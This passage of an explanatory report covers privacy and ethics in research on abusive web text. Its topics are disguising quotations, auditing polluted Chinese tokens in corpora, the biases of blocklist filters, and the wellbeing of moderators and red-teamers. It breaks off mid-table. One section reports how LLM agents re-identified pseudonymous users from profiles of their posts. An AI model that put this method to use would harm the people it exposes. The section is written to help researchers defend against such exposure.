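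These are small studies in which one or two people searched by hand, and search engines have changed since. However, a study of another platform had similar results. Reagle reports that Ayers and colleagues examined 112 health papers about Twitter in 2018 and could identify at least one account holder in 84% of the papers that quoted a tweet.

Some of the disguised quotations that Reagle traced had barely been changed. One paper added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, and others changed only punctuation or only names and places. Another team reworded its quotations well enough that none of the three search services found them, but it printed the titles of the discussions they came from, so Reagle opened those discussions and found all five messages. Quotations were much harder to trace in papers that drew on a dozen or more subreddits, because there was much more text to search.

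Reagle also traced quotations in four papers to posts that users had since deleted, because the archive behind RedditSearch had kept copies. A person who regrets a message and deletes it may reasonably think it is gone, but a paper that quotes it can make it public again without the researcher noticing.

In the record about Eastvale, "skelvin" and "Eastvale" are the most useful search terms because they are rare. Reagle and Gaur recommend replacing unusual words first, then rearranging the sentence or removing parts of it. The placeholders spare readers the slur and also make the message harder to find, because "Go home, you filthy [SLUR], nobody in [PLACE] wants you" resembles many other posts. But a reader who knows the forum and the date has only a few posts to check and will recognise the message at once, so the author should drop the forum's name and shorten the date to "2025".

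Rules of thumb for rewording a quotation can't replace testing whether a search still finds the source. One participant in the follow-up changed several words and the sentence structure, and Google still returned the original. Reagle could not trace any of the eight quotations in a paper whose author routinely searched for each source and reworded the quotation again if the search found it. Another author also tested their quotations, but with general Google searches. By restricting the search to Reddit and using the year given in the paper, Reagle found 12 of its 17 messages. A useful test has to include everything the paper reveals about where and when a message appeared.

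Rewording also has opponents. The author who tested so thoroughly once presented altered quotations to a group of sociologists, who were upset to learn that the words weren't authentic. Their objection was reasonable, because rewording can misstate how severe a message is. In the follow-up, for example, a word spinner changed "toxic" to "hazardous". Authors who reword should say so and check that the new version is about as hostile as the original.

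Some Reddit users in Reagle's sample welcomed the attention that a paper brought them, which is a good reason to ask people whether they want to be disguised when they created something they may be proud of. This hardly applies to the writer of the Eastvale message, who is unlikely to want credit for it.

### Language models can search for a person instead of a sentence

Rewording posts defeats a search for particular words, but a language model can still work out what the posts reveal about their author, such as a profession, a former employer and a home town, and look for someone who fits. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the team knew the right answers. The team condensed each person's posts into a profile, removed names,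 links and user names, and gave the result to an agent, a language model that can search the web on its own. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that such people are much easier to identify than most users with pseudonyms. Using their data to test re-identification was still sensible, because it exposed nobody's secret. A team could test its own masking the same way, with data from people who have already made their identity public.

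Redaction also appears to have failed for several scientists who had been promised some privacy. The AI company Anthropic published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Li tried to identify 24 of them for *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) and, according to Lermen and colleagues, succeeded with 6. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 who had talked about their past research, and their agent appears to have identified 9. It also named two people whose published work didn't fit the interview. The researchers couldn't fully confirm the matches in either study, so both success rates are approximate.

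Paraphrasing does little against this method. Lermen and colleagues began by summarising the Hacker News posts, and still identified people from the facts, which a faithful paraphrase would also preserve. A better defence is to make the facts vaguer, for example by changing "a vet in Eastvale" to "someone who works with animals".

Users are much easier to identify when there is more of their text to work with. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them again. At a threshold where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is a serious drawback of numbered placeholders for people, because if a dataset contains 200 messages by [USER-7], a reader can use all 200 to build a profile. Unless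 the study follows people over time, it is safer to give every message a new number, or none.

One sentence such as the Eastvale message reveals very little about its author. Lermen and colleagues worked from much longer material, so their success rates apply, at least roughly, to released chat logs and posting histories but not to a single quotation in a paper. The risk from such releases has probably grown, because stronger models have replaced the ones they used. Earlier privacy research had concluded that the only generally effective protection for structured data, such as film ratings, was not to release it. Lermen and colleagues think free text now deserves the same reconsideration.

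### A performer's name with one character missing

Most of the failures described so far took some effort to exploit, but one in a 2025 paper took almost none. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the vocabularies of language models for traces of pornography and gambling spam in their training data. One of its main examples is a token that consists of an adult performer's name in Chinese. The paper replaces one character of the name with an asterisk "for privacy concerns" and blurs her photograph.

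They also printed her name in Roman letters next to the masked version and gave the token's index. The index is the token's position in a vocabulary that anyone can download, so even a reader who knows no Chinese can look up the missing character. The full Chinese name appears in the appendix, in the instructions for the token labellers and in the classifier template. The ethics statement links to the source of the photograph.

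A more careful edit would have caught all of this, but readers could still have identified her. Zhang and colleagues remark that she is the only adult performer whose Chinese name is a token in this vocabulary. The vocabulary file is public and has about 1,600 Chinese tokens of more than two characters, so a patient reader could find her name from that remark alone, even if the paper masked it completely.

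Consistent masking could still have helped the performer. She is a public figure under that name, so printing it reveals no secret, but the paper classes it as undesirable content, and she might prefer that people who search for her name not find an academic article that says so. Before publication, an author can search the finished file for every form of a masked name, including other alphabets, nicknames, links and the text inside screenshots, which in this case would have taken a few minutes.

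It might have been better to choose a different example. Zhang and colleagues picked this token because three shorter pieces of the name are also tokens and relate to nothing else, which let them check their estimate at several points. If the name of a gambling site had the same property, it could have worked as well without involving a person. They used the index to estimate how often the name appears in the training data, so readers couldn't have repeated the calculation if the index had been withheld.

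### A key file for those who need to check

Masking names makes a dataset harder for outsiders to check and reuse. They can't confirm that [SITE-12] is a harassment forum or see whether it has changed since the study. They also can't combine a dataset that uses keyed hashes with their own.

The remedy is a key file, which lists each placeholder with the name behind it, each reworded quotation with its source, and any secret keys. Teams need something like it for their own work. *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* advises them to keep a spreadsheet of original phrases, sources and disguises to coordinate and check their work. Without such a record, one team in Reagle's interviews put original quotations into its draft, reworded them, then swapped quotations in and out as reviewers asked for changes. Each member probably assumed that someone else had reworded the new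 ones, and Reagle traced at least seven of them to their sources.

The team can deposit an encrypted copy with a party that both it and outsiders trust, such as a university's data archive. Without releasing the file, the archive could check a random sample of placeholders and report how many were correct. If another team wanted to know which sites the two datasets shared, the archive could hash that team's list with the secret key and return only the matches. It would have to limit the size of such lists, because someone who submitted all 411.6 million registered domains would learn the name of every site in the study.

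The key file is also the most dangerous document in the project, because a single leak undoes every mask. It should contain only what later checks are likely to need. Other researchers may well need to know which forum a team studied, but they will rarely need to know that marsh_kettle91 wrote the message about Eastvale. The team can keep site names and user names in separate files and destroy the user-name file as soon as it has finished its own checks.

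## What can be learned from terms alone, without reproducing the texts?

In term-level analysis, researchers count single words or phrases, sort them into categories, and publish the rates instead of the passages, so they have no quotations to disguise. For the invented forum data, a paper could report that "skelvin" occurs 410 times per million words on [SITE-12] and 3 times per million on [SITE-7]. Readers can learn from these rates where the abuse is concentrated.

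The simplest method is to count matches against a fixed list of terms, such as a dictionary of slurs. This finds only the terms that the list's compilers thought to include. Alternatively, a program can extract the strings that appear most often in a corpus, and people or a classifier can then label them. Recent audits of Chinese web text have taken this second approach, using the method that language models use to split text into tokens.

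### How a spam phrase becomes one token

Most language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method of data compression. A program starts with small units of text, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, joins it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The Digital Orientalist's *To Merge or Not to Merge* (2025) gives the example of "hello", which starts as five single-letter tokens. If "he" and "lo" become tokens, the word shrinks to three tokens ("he", "l" and "lo"), and further merges through "hel" can make it a single token.

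Chinese has no spaces between words, so the same process can join whole phrases. Suppose each English word below stands for one Chinese character. Fifty copies of a spam page contain the phrase "tea shop open now". In other texts, "tea shop" occurs 10 times, "open now" 5 times, "open door" 30 times and "tea cup" 20 times.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
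| 1 | tea + shop | 60 | teashop |
| 2 | open + now | 55 | opennow |
| 3 | teashop + opennow | 50 | teashopopennow |

After three merges, the whole advertisement is one token, while "open door" and "tea cup" are still split into several. This happens because BPE merges the most frequent adjacent pair of tokens at each step, and spammers repeat the same phrases more than other writers do.

The fragments "teashop" and "opennow" stay in the vocabulary even if they rarely occur outside the advertisement. *LiteToken* (2026) calls such leftovers "intermediate merge residues" and proposes a way to remove them. Because of these residues, researchers who count distinct tokens can count one spam phrase several times.

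English tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, usually split it at spaces first, so "tea shop open now" could never become one token. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* compares vocabularies of 150,000 tokens trained on Chinese and English text from Common Crawl. The Chinese vocabulary had 76,404 polluted entries and the English one had 413. This difference doesn't mean that the English web is cleaner, because English spam mostly consists of ordinary words in a telling order, which a count of single tokens can't detect.

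### Polluted tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues, who partly masked a performer's name but failed to protect the performer, studied the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for later models, including GPT-5. They focused on its roughly 1,600 long Chinese tokens, which have at least three characters and so can form a recognisable phrase. They call a token polluted if it encodes "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content".

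Twelve native speakers labelled the tokens. Six were experts with doctorates in subjects such as Chinese linguistics and sociology, and six were undergraduates. If they couldn't tell what a token meant, they searched Google for the exact string in private browsing mode, so that their search history would not affect the results. If at least three of the first five results were pornographic or gambling pages, that counted as evidence for the corresponding label. The search mattered because many tokens are euphemisms. For example, one harmless-looking phrase about a plant was the name of pornographic software. Labelling single terms can therefore still expose people to the material behind them, and the instructions told labellers to have Google blur explicit results.

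They labelled 773 tokens as polluted, or 46.6% of the long Chinese tokens. Of these, 459 concerned gambling, 219 adult content, 47 online video and 14 unofficial games, and 34 were anomalous phrases with no clear use. "Polluted" is broader than "harmful", since it includes phrases like "watch online". Gambling and adult content alone make up about 41% of the long Chinese tokens.

GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones. The older GPT-4's vocabulary contained no polluted tokens.

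The 46.6% is a share of distinct vocabulary entries, so it does not directly measure how much polluted text OpenAI used. It is also a poor basis for comparing models. In the same study, a classifier found 6 polluted tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 and 17 in DeepSeek-V3's, but the shares were 5.77% and 0.17% because Llama 3 has only about 100 long Chinese tokens and DeepSeek-V3 has about 10,000.

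### Estimating frequency from a token's position

BPE tends to create frequent tokens first, so a token's position in the vocabulary is a clue to how often it occurred in the text used to build it. To make use of this, Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on open corpora in which they could count every token. They then fitted a curve of the form

F(i) = a × iᵇ

where *i* is the token's position, *F* is its frequency, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data, with *b* negative. They fitted one curve through the middle of the points and two others near the upper and lower edges. There are also strict limits on any token's frequency. "Teashop" can't occur more often than "tea", or less often than a longer token that contains it.

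They tested the method on mC4, a multilingual web corpus. It estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, nearly half again as much as the measured 2.14%. When they applied the upper and lower curves from one corpus to another, the range contained the true frequency of at least 96% of polluted tokens in three of the four test corpora, but only 60% to 69% in the fourth, Dolma. The method seems accurate enough to distinguish 3% from 30%, but not 2% from 3%.

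Its boldest use was an estimate that pages related to the performer with the partly masked name made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. Zhang and colleagues estimated the frequency of her name from its position, then divided by its frequency within pages that mention her. As a check, they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, which placed the name within 3% of its position in OpenAI's vocabulary. This shows that a 0.5% share could have produced the vocabulary, but other mixtures of text might have too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the figure because OpenAI has not published the training data.

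They also state that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", which is doubtful. The two tokens are so close in the vocabulary that the fitted curve gives them almost the same frequency. The formula they cite also multiplies frequency by length, and the name's greater length accounts for nearly all of the difference.

More generally, a vocabulary reflects the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. DeepSeek, for example, built its tokenizer from a 24-gigabyte corpus, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large model. OpenAI's newer models reuse GPT-4o's vocabulary, so a polluted token in it is weak evidence of what data OpenAI collected for them.

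### Training a tokenizer to audit a corpus

When a corpus is public, researchers don't need to infer its contents from somebody else's vocabulary. In the audit reported in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, a 2026 study with the same first author as the work on OpenAI's vocabulary, the team trained new tokenizers on samples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Read documents from the beginning of the corpus until the sample is large enough.
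2. Train a BPE tokenizer on the sample and count how often each token occurs.
3. Search the web for each token and give the results to a language model trained on the earlier expert labels, which assigns a category.
4. Add up the frequencies in each category.

With a sample of 0.25%, the estimated category shares had an average relative error of 4.25% compared with the full corpus. Training and counting ran 148.4 times as fast and needed about one thirty-sixth of the memory. The sample recovered only 76.83% of the tokens found in the full corpus, though their estimated frequencies were very close to the true ones. The method therefore suits estimating how common gambling spam is, but a team looking for a rare new slur could easily miss it.

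Reading from the beginning can also give an unrepresentative sample if a corpus is sorted by site or topic. In the audit's test on Common Crawl, random sampling was no more accurate and took 22 times as long, but that result may not hold for a corpus arranged differently.

The team audited 11 open corpora, or their Chinese portions. The table gives shares of all occurrences of tokens with at least three Chinese characters. The total also includes games, online video and anomalous phrases.

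| Corpus | All pollution (%) | Adult (%) | Gambling (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSCAR | 83.38 | 76.10 | 0.56 |
| mC4 | 25.41 | 0.31 | 23.17 |
| HPLT | 4.95 | 1.95 | 1.61 |
| CulturaX | 3.36 | 0.15 | 2.45 |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ROOTS | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| WanJuan | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| MAP-CC | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| SkyPile | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CCI3 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
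| WuDao | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The large differences are convincing and fit how the corpora were built. OSCAR is meant to be raw web text, whereas the least polluted corpora come from more selective sources or were filtered more heavily. Pollution was 2.35% in the full version of ChineseWebText and 0.50% in the cleaner version.

The order of the last five corpora is much less reliable, because the classifier mislabelled 2.68% of the test tokens. When the team introduced random errors at that rate into its Common Crawl results, the totals moved by at most 1.55 percentage points. The same test would raise WuDao's polluted share from 0.50% to about 3.2%, because nearly all of its tokens are normal, and even a small error rate would mislabel more of them than there are polluted tokens. The actual error rate on such a clean corpus may be lower, but the audit did not measure it.

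Some of its printed examples look like errors. One token from SkyPile, labelled as adult content, has the English gloss "sex and accuracy". The Chinese character for "sex" is also a common suffix, like the English "-ity", so the token is almost certainly the end of a phrase like "reliability and accuracy". A token from WuDao in the same category names two medical complaints. Printing the terms allowed readers to spot these mistakes, which they could not have done from category totals alone.

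### What is 68.72% a share of?

The team also audited the Chinese part of Common Crawl, using a 1% sample of the February crawl from each of six years.

| Year | All pollution (%) | Adult (%) | Gambling (%) | Online video (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 35.35 | 24.73 | 5.31 | 3.93 |
| 2022 | 61.87 | 54.53 | 1.05 | 4.75 |
| 2023 | 62.90 | 55.86 | 0.54 | 4.89 |
| 2024 | 34.83 | 28.01 | 1.48 | 3.86 |
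| 2025 | 38.01 | 30.53 | 0.74 | 5.05 |
| 2026 | 79.52 | 68.72 | 0.21 | 8.39 |

The paper's introduction describes 68.72% as the share of the 2026 snapshot that is adult content. The figure is a percentage of the long tokens counted, not of pages, so it does not show that two-thirds of Chinese web pages are pornographic. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so the calculation leaves out much of an ordinary article but includes the stock phrases on a spam page.

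If a sample contains nine ordinary articles with 20 long tokens each and one spam page with 600, the spam page supplies 77% of the long tokens (600 of 780) but only 10% of the pages. Pollution can also occur within an otherwise normal page. Zhang and colleagues found a news article in mC4 with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom. A page-level audit might class the article as news, while a token count would include all 67 repetitions.

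The two studies also give very different figures for mC4, 2.14% in 2025 and 25.41% in 2026. The earlier study's formula divides by all Chinese tokens, weighted by length, while the audit divides by long tokens only. They also used different samples and labelling procedures, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the denominator. A paper that reports a rate should name the denominator in the same sentence and, if possible, add the share of documents affected.

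Common Crawl does not represent the Chinese web either. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) points out that it covers only part of the web and is not a representative sample, because its crawler favours domains that many other pages link to. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech so that researchers can study it. The rise from 38.01% to 79.52% between 2025 and 2026 may reflect a change in the web, but with one crawl per year, it could also be due to the crawler reaching a few large networks of spam sites that February.

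### Choosing which tokens to read by their embeddings

A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens is tedious to read and contains material people may prefer not to see. A September 2025 analysis of gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI released for free download, used the models' weights to find the odd tokens first.

A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding's L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Training changes the embeddings, so an unusual norm can indicate that something unusual happened to a token during training. In gpt-oss, about 936 tokens had very small norms, probably because they never occurred in training. The English tokens with the largest norms were mostly common words or words frequent in code and reasoning. Among tokens with characters outside the basic English set, those with the largest norms included many phrases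 from Chinese gambling and adult sites, as well as pieces of words in Abkhaz, Armenian and other languages.

The analyst could therefore start with a few dozen candidates instead of the whole vocabulary. A large norm doesn't mean a token is harmful, as the English words show, and a token with an ordinary norm may still be polluted. So a person or a classifier still has to judge each term.

The next step was to ask OpenAI's models what 50 of these Chinese tokens meant, four times per model. A model receives a token as a number, without its spelling, so it can hardly translate a token that was absent from its training data. Several models repeatedly recognised an explicit phrase, which is good evidence that the phrase occurred in their training data. The answers for other tokens were wrong every time, perhaps because those tokens were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare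 or absent in the training data.

To find out where the phrases came from, the analysis compared the number of correct answers for each phrase with its number of search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The rank correlation was 0.448, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings are identical. This is only weak evidence that GitHub was a source, because a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too. Some of the GitHub results were lists of strings for moderators to block, so a model may have learned pornographic phrases from these lists.

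### Harmless parts and changing vocabulary

A term can also mislead because its meaning depends on its neighbours. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* gives the example of "Beijing" and "car racing", two normal Chinese tokens that together refer to a form of lottery betting. Listing the words separately would flag travel guides and sports news, and omitting the combination would miss the gambling. BPE can discover the joined phrase, but not a combination spread over a sentence.

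Fixed lists also go out of date and transfer poorly from one corpus to another. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora, 96.4% occurred in a single corpus, and only 252 occurred in at least eight.

To measure change over time, the team compared the lists of tokens found in consecutive years of Common Crawl. They used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.20 for adult content and 0.15 for gambling, compared with 0.48 for normal content. If two lists are equally long, these overlaps mean last year's list contains only a third of this year's adult tokens and about a quarter of its gambling tokens.

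An old list is somewhat more useful than these figures suggest. Part of the apparent change is sampling noise, since even two small samples from the same year would differ. The most common adult terms also last longer. Among the ten most frequent adult tokens, the overlap was 0.53, so about seven carried over from one year to the next. An old list may therefore still catch a good deal of adult spam, but it will be poor at detecting what is new. Gambling brands, however, changed quickly even among the most frequent tokens.

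### What blocklists delete

A blocklist uses term counts to decide which documents to remove, and a single match can be enough. Early audits showed that this filtering could remove too little or too much. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what a blocklist had removed from C4, a widely used English corpus.

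C4's builders deleted every document containing a word from a public list of "bad" words, originally written to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. When Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter, it grew from 365 million to 395 million documents, and from 156 billion to 198 billion tokens. The deleted documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 427 for those that remained. A likely reason is that a long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so this kind of filter tends to remove documents for their length as well as their content.

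They sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, health, law or politics. In a sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some web pages, particularly if it associated swearing with certain dialects. Still, a gap this wide is hard to dismiss. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build corpora from the web.

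Later work found related problems. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open corpora. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and checked which named people were removed. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of this difference reflects real pornography, since pornographic actor was the occupation most often removed for Western women. Another list, intended for hate speech, removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. One of its five most frequent matches was "married to", which suggests nobody had checked the list against ordinary text.

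*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, examined four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The difference between the groups is informative, but both rates are high because unflagged sentences were excluded, so 76.8% is not the chance that a typical sentence about a transgender person will be deleted.

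Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this percentage wouldn't hold for a random sample. One filter, a toxicity classifier, flagged a sentence describing how a doctor examines a wart, and a student objected that removing it would deprive people with the condition of health information.

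Newer tools don't necessarily solve the problem. All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, and two of them matched the C4 word list's results more closely than the other filters did. Replacing the list with a quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble good writing, doesn't solve it either. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one such filter, trained to select text like Wikipedia's, removed about 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

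AI safety researchers write blocklists too, and have to choose between missing harmful documents and deleting harmless ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a list of terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" to filter out stories and essays about AI turning against people. The researchers aimed to catch all 230 relevant documents in a hand-labelled set while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list mostly caught texts about science, software, biology, and military or government matters. This may be acceptable in an experiment that needs to exclude a subject almost completely, but anyone who reuses the list for ordinary data cleaning would lose a lot of useful text.

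A blocklist does less damage when a match only sends a document to a classifier or a person for review. A team that deletes every match can sample the deleted documents and publish the share that were harmless, broken down by term. Terms like "married to" would then stand out quickly. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now seldom publish their filtering code or results, so outsiders can rarely do this check themselves.

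### When a list of terms becomes harmful content

The 2026 audit came with a public dataset of 630,684 token records, each with a category, an explanation and web context. The records form 92,972 trees. Each tree has a short token at its root and longer tokens containing it below, so a reviewer can examine related spam phrases together. Someone cleaning a corpus can also see that "Beijing" is harmless by itself and avoid blocking it.

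The same features make the release hazardous. A list of adult and gambling terms with search evidence can serve as a directory of the sites behind them. The paper's appendix gives an adult performer's name as the root of one tree, with its variants and a figure showing search results. Some tokens labelled "anomalous" also look like personal names, and a label such as "anomalous" or "adult content" beside a name implies something about a person, accurate or not. The ethics statement says the examples are only for documenting pollution and that future researchers should use them with caution, but it does not discuss the people named in the data.

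Leaving out the context would make the labels much harder to check, because many polluted phrases look innocent on their own. The "sex and accuracy" error shows why outsiders need to be able to question a category, but they may not need the search results themselves. The team could record "gambling: 4 of the first 5 results, searched in May 2026", and anyone who doubted it could repeat the search. Search results change, so the team would also need to keep a dated copy of the originals, which it could deposit with the key file.

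Personal names need separate treatment because even a name listed with only a category can do harm. The team could replace each name with a numbered placeholder and publish its frequency, rounded so that nobody can match it to a public corpus. Common phrases such as "watch online" don't identify anyone and can stay. The team would also have to check the trees, since masking a name at the root doesn't help if the longer tokens below still contain it.

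## What does exposure do to annotators and researchers, and what reduces it?

Masking names and publishing only counts can protect readers and the people in the data, but somebody still has to read the original texts. Psychologists use several overlapping terms for the harm this can cause. Vicarious trauma is lasting distress from other people's suffering, and it can change how people see themselves and the world, such as by making them believe that most people can't be trusted. Secondary traumatic stress is closer to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but occurs in people who only saw or read about the event. Its symptoms include unwanted memories, avoidance and feeling on edge. Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness about work, and it also occurs in jobs without disturbing material. Nearly all the evidence comes from symptom questionnaires, which can't establish a diagnosis.

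### Distress among moderators and annotators

The best-studied group is content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on a platform. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderators. Ten questions covered anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the previous week. Of those surveyed, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress, and a third scored at a level associated with clinical depression. An earlier survey put 34.6% in the moderate-to-severe range. The newer figure is more reliable, at least for that company, because the earlier survey was open to anyone online, so its response rate is unknown and some respondents may not have been moderators.

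Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly (confidence interval 0.6 to 8.4). Those who saw it even less often scored about the same as the weekly or monthly group, so the pattern looks more like a threshold than a steady rise. The survey can't show that the content caused the difference, because moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more of it distressing. Other parts of a job matter too, since half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

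Much less research covers data annotators, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Trauma behind the algorithm*, a philosophical analysis of published accounts. Some of these accounts concern Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual material for OpenAI. These accounts are good evidence that such work can cause severe distress, but they don't show how often it does. Mild material can also disturb people. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites a report from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which prepares language data for research, that labelling news articles for a fairly harmless task had given annotators nightmares.

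### People who test AI models

Red-teamers try to make an AI model produce harmful output so its developer can fix the problem. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) explains that they may have to take on the role of a racist or a terrorist, plan how that person would misuse the system, and judge the results. It also notes the lack of much empirical research on how this work affects them.

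*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming carries a risk of moral injury that moderation does not, because testers help to create the material they read. Moral injury is the guilt and shame people feel after doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their deepest beliefs. In earlier interviews, red-teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness.

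The argument relies heavily on comparisons with other groups. American veterans who had killed in war, for example, had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. To answer the objection that red-teamers harm nobody and know it, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated woman. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text.

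The experiment is good evidence against the claim that pretending can't hurt anyone, but it measured a brief reaction rather than lasting injury. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about the work. Red-teaming probably harms some people, but nobody has a sound estimate of how many. The paper's figure for content moderators is not a reliable substitute. Pendse and colleagues report that 93.1% of moderators in an earlier survey were in the moderate-to-severe range, whereas Spence and DeMarco give 34.6% for what appears to be the same survey.

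### Blurred and colourless images

Most experiments on protecting reviewers have altered the images they see. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, studied Google moderators doing their normal jobs. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that the moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then 76 of them switched to greyscale and 37 to blurred images for another two. Positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, while negative mood didn't change with either. All the moderators saw the unaltered images first, so they could compare the two and may have expected to feel better.

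Das and colleagues tested whether people do better when they control the blur. Crowd workers each classified nine images as sexual, violent, safe or other. Some saw unblurred images, and some saw a blur they couldn't change. The rest saw a strong blur they could adjust with a slider, or clear from a small area by clicking on it or hovering over it. The table gives accuracy relative to unblurred images and the share of workers who said this job would leave them emotionally drained.

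| Design | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Would feel drained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 | 19% |
| Strong blur, slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to clear | −1.6 | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to clear | +0.4 | 18% |

Completion times did not differ significantly. Das and colleagues recommend the hover design, which preserved accuracy and gave the lowest exhaustion scores. The design is a reasonable choice, but the scores are weak evidence that it protects people, because participants had seen only nine images and were imagining a whole career. Judging from the percentages, the groups also seem to have had only 30 to 40 people each, and the balance of good and bad feelings after the task did not differ significantly between designs.

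More elaborate filters have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring part of an image reduced reported distress by about 26% on average, and 103 of 107 people could still tell what the image showed. A filter that made photographs look like paintings sometimes made viewers more uneasy, and some participants compared the result to disturbing art.

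In the strongest test so far, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or blurred. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. Participants then read science articles for five minutes, during which those who had seen altered images had no fewer unwanted memories of them than those who had seen the originals.

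In a second experiment, 365 people chose whether to see images unaltered, blurred or in greyscale. Seventy percent chose unaltered images, about half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blur or greyscale fared no better in mood or anxiety and found their unwanted memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen the altered images. Most of them still believed that the alteration had softened the impact. One possible reason it didn't is that people imagined what they couldn't see. Those with blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing detail.

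Few of these participants had worked as moderators, and each saw every image in the same format. A control that works image by image, like the hover design, might still help. But a team that only turns on greyscale has little reason to think this protects its annotators.

### Softened text

Blurring hides the visible details of a photograph, but abusive text hurts through its meaning, which annotators have to judge. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to soften text without hiding too much. Eighty Korean speakers moderated 100 news comments, half of them hateful, for an invented news site. One group saw the original wording, a second saw comments with the target of the abuse covered, and a third saw milder paraphrases of the offensive expressions. A fourth group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original. Mood scores in the table run from −24 to +24, with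 higher scores meaning better mood.

| Version | Mood before | Mood after | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
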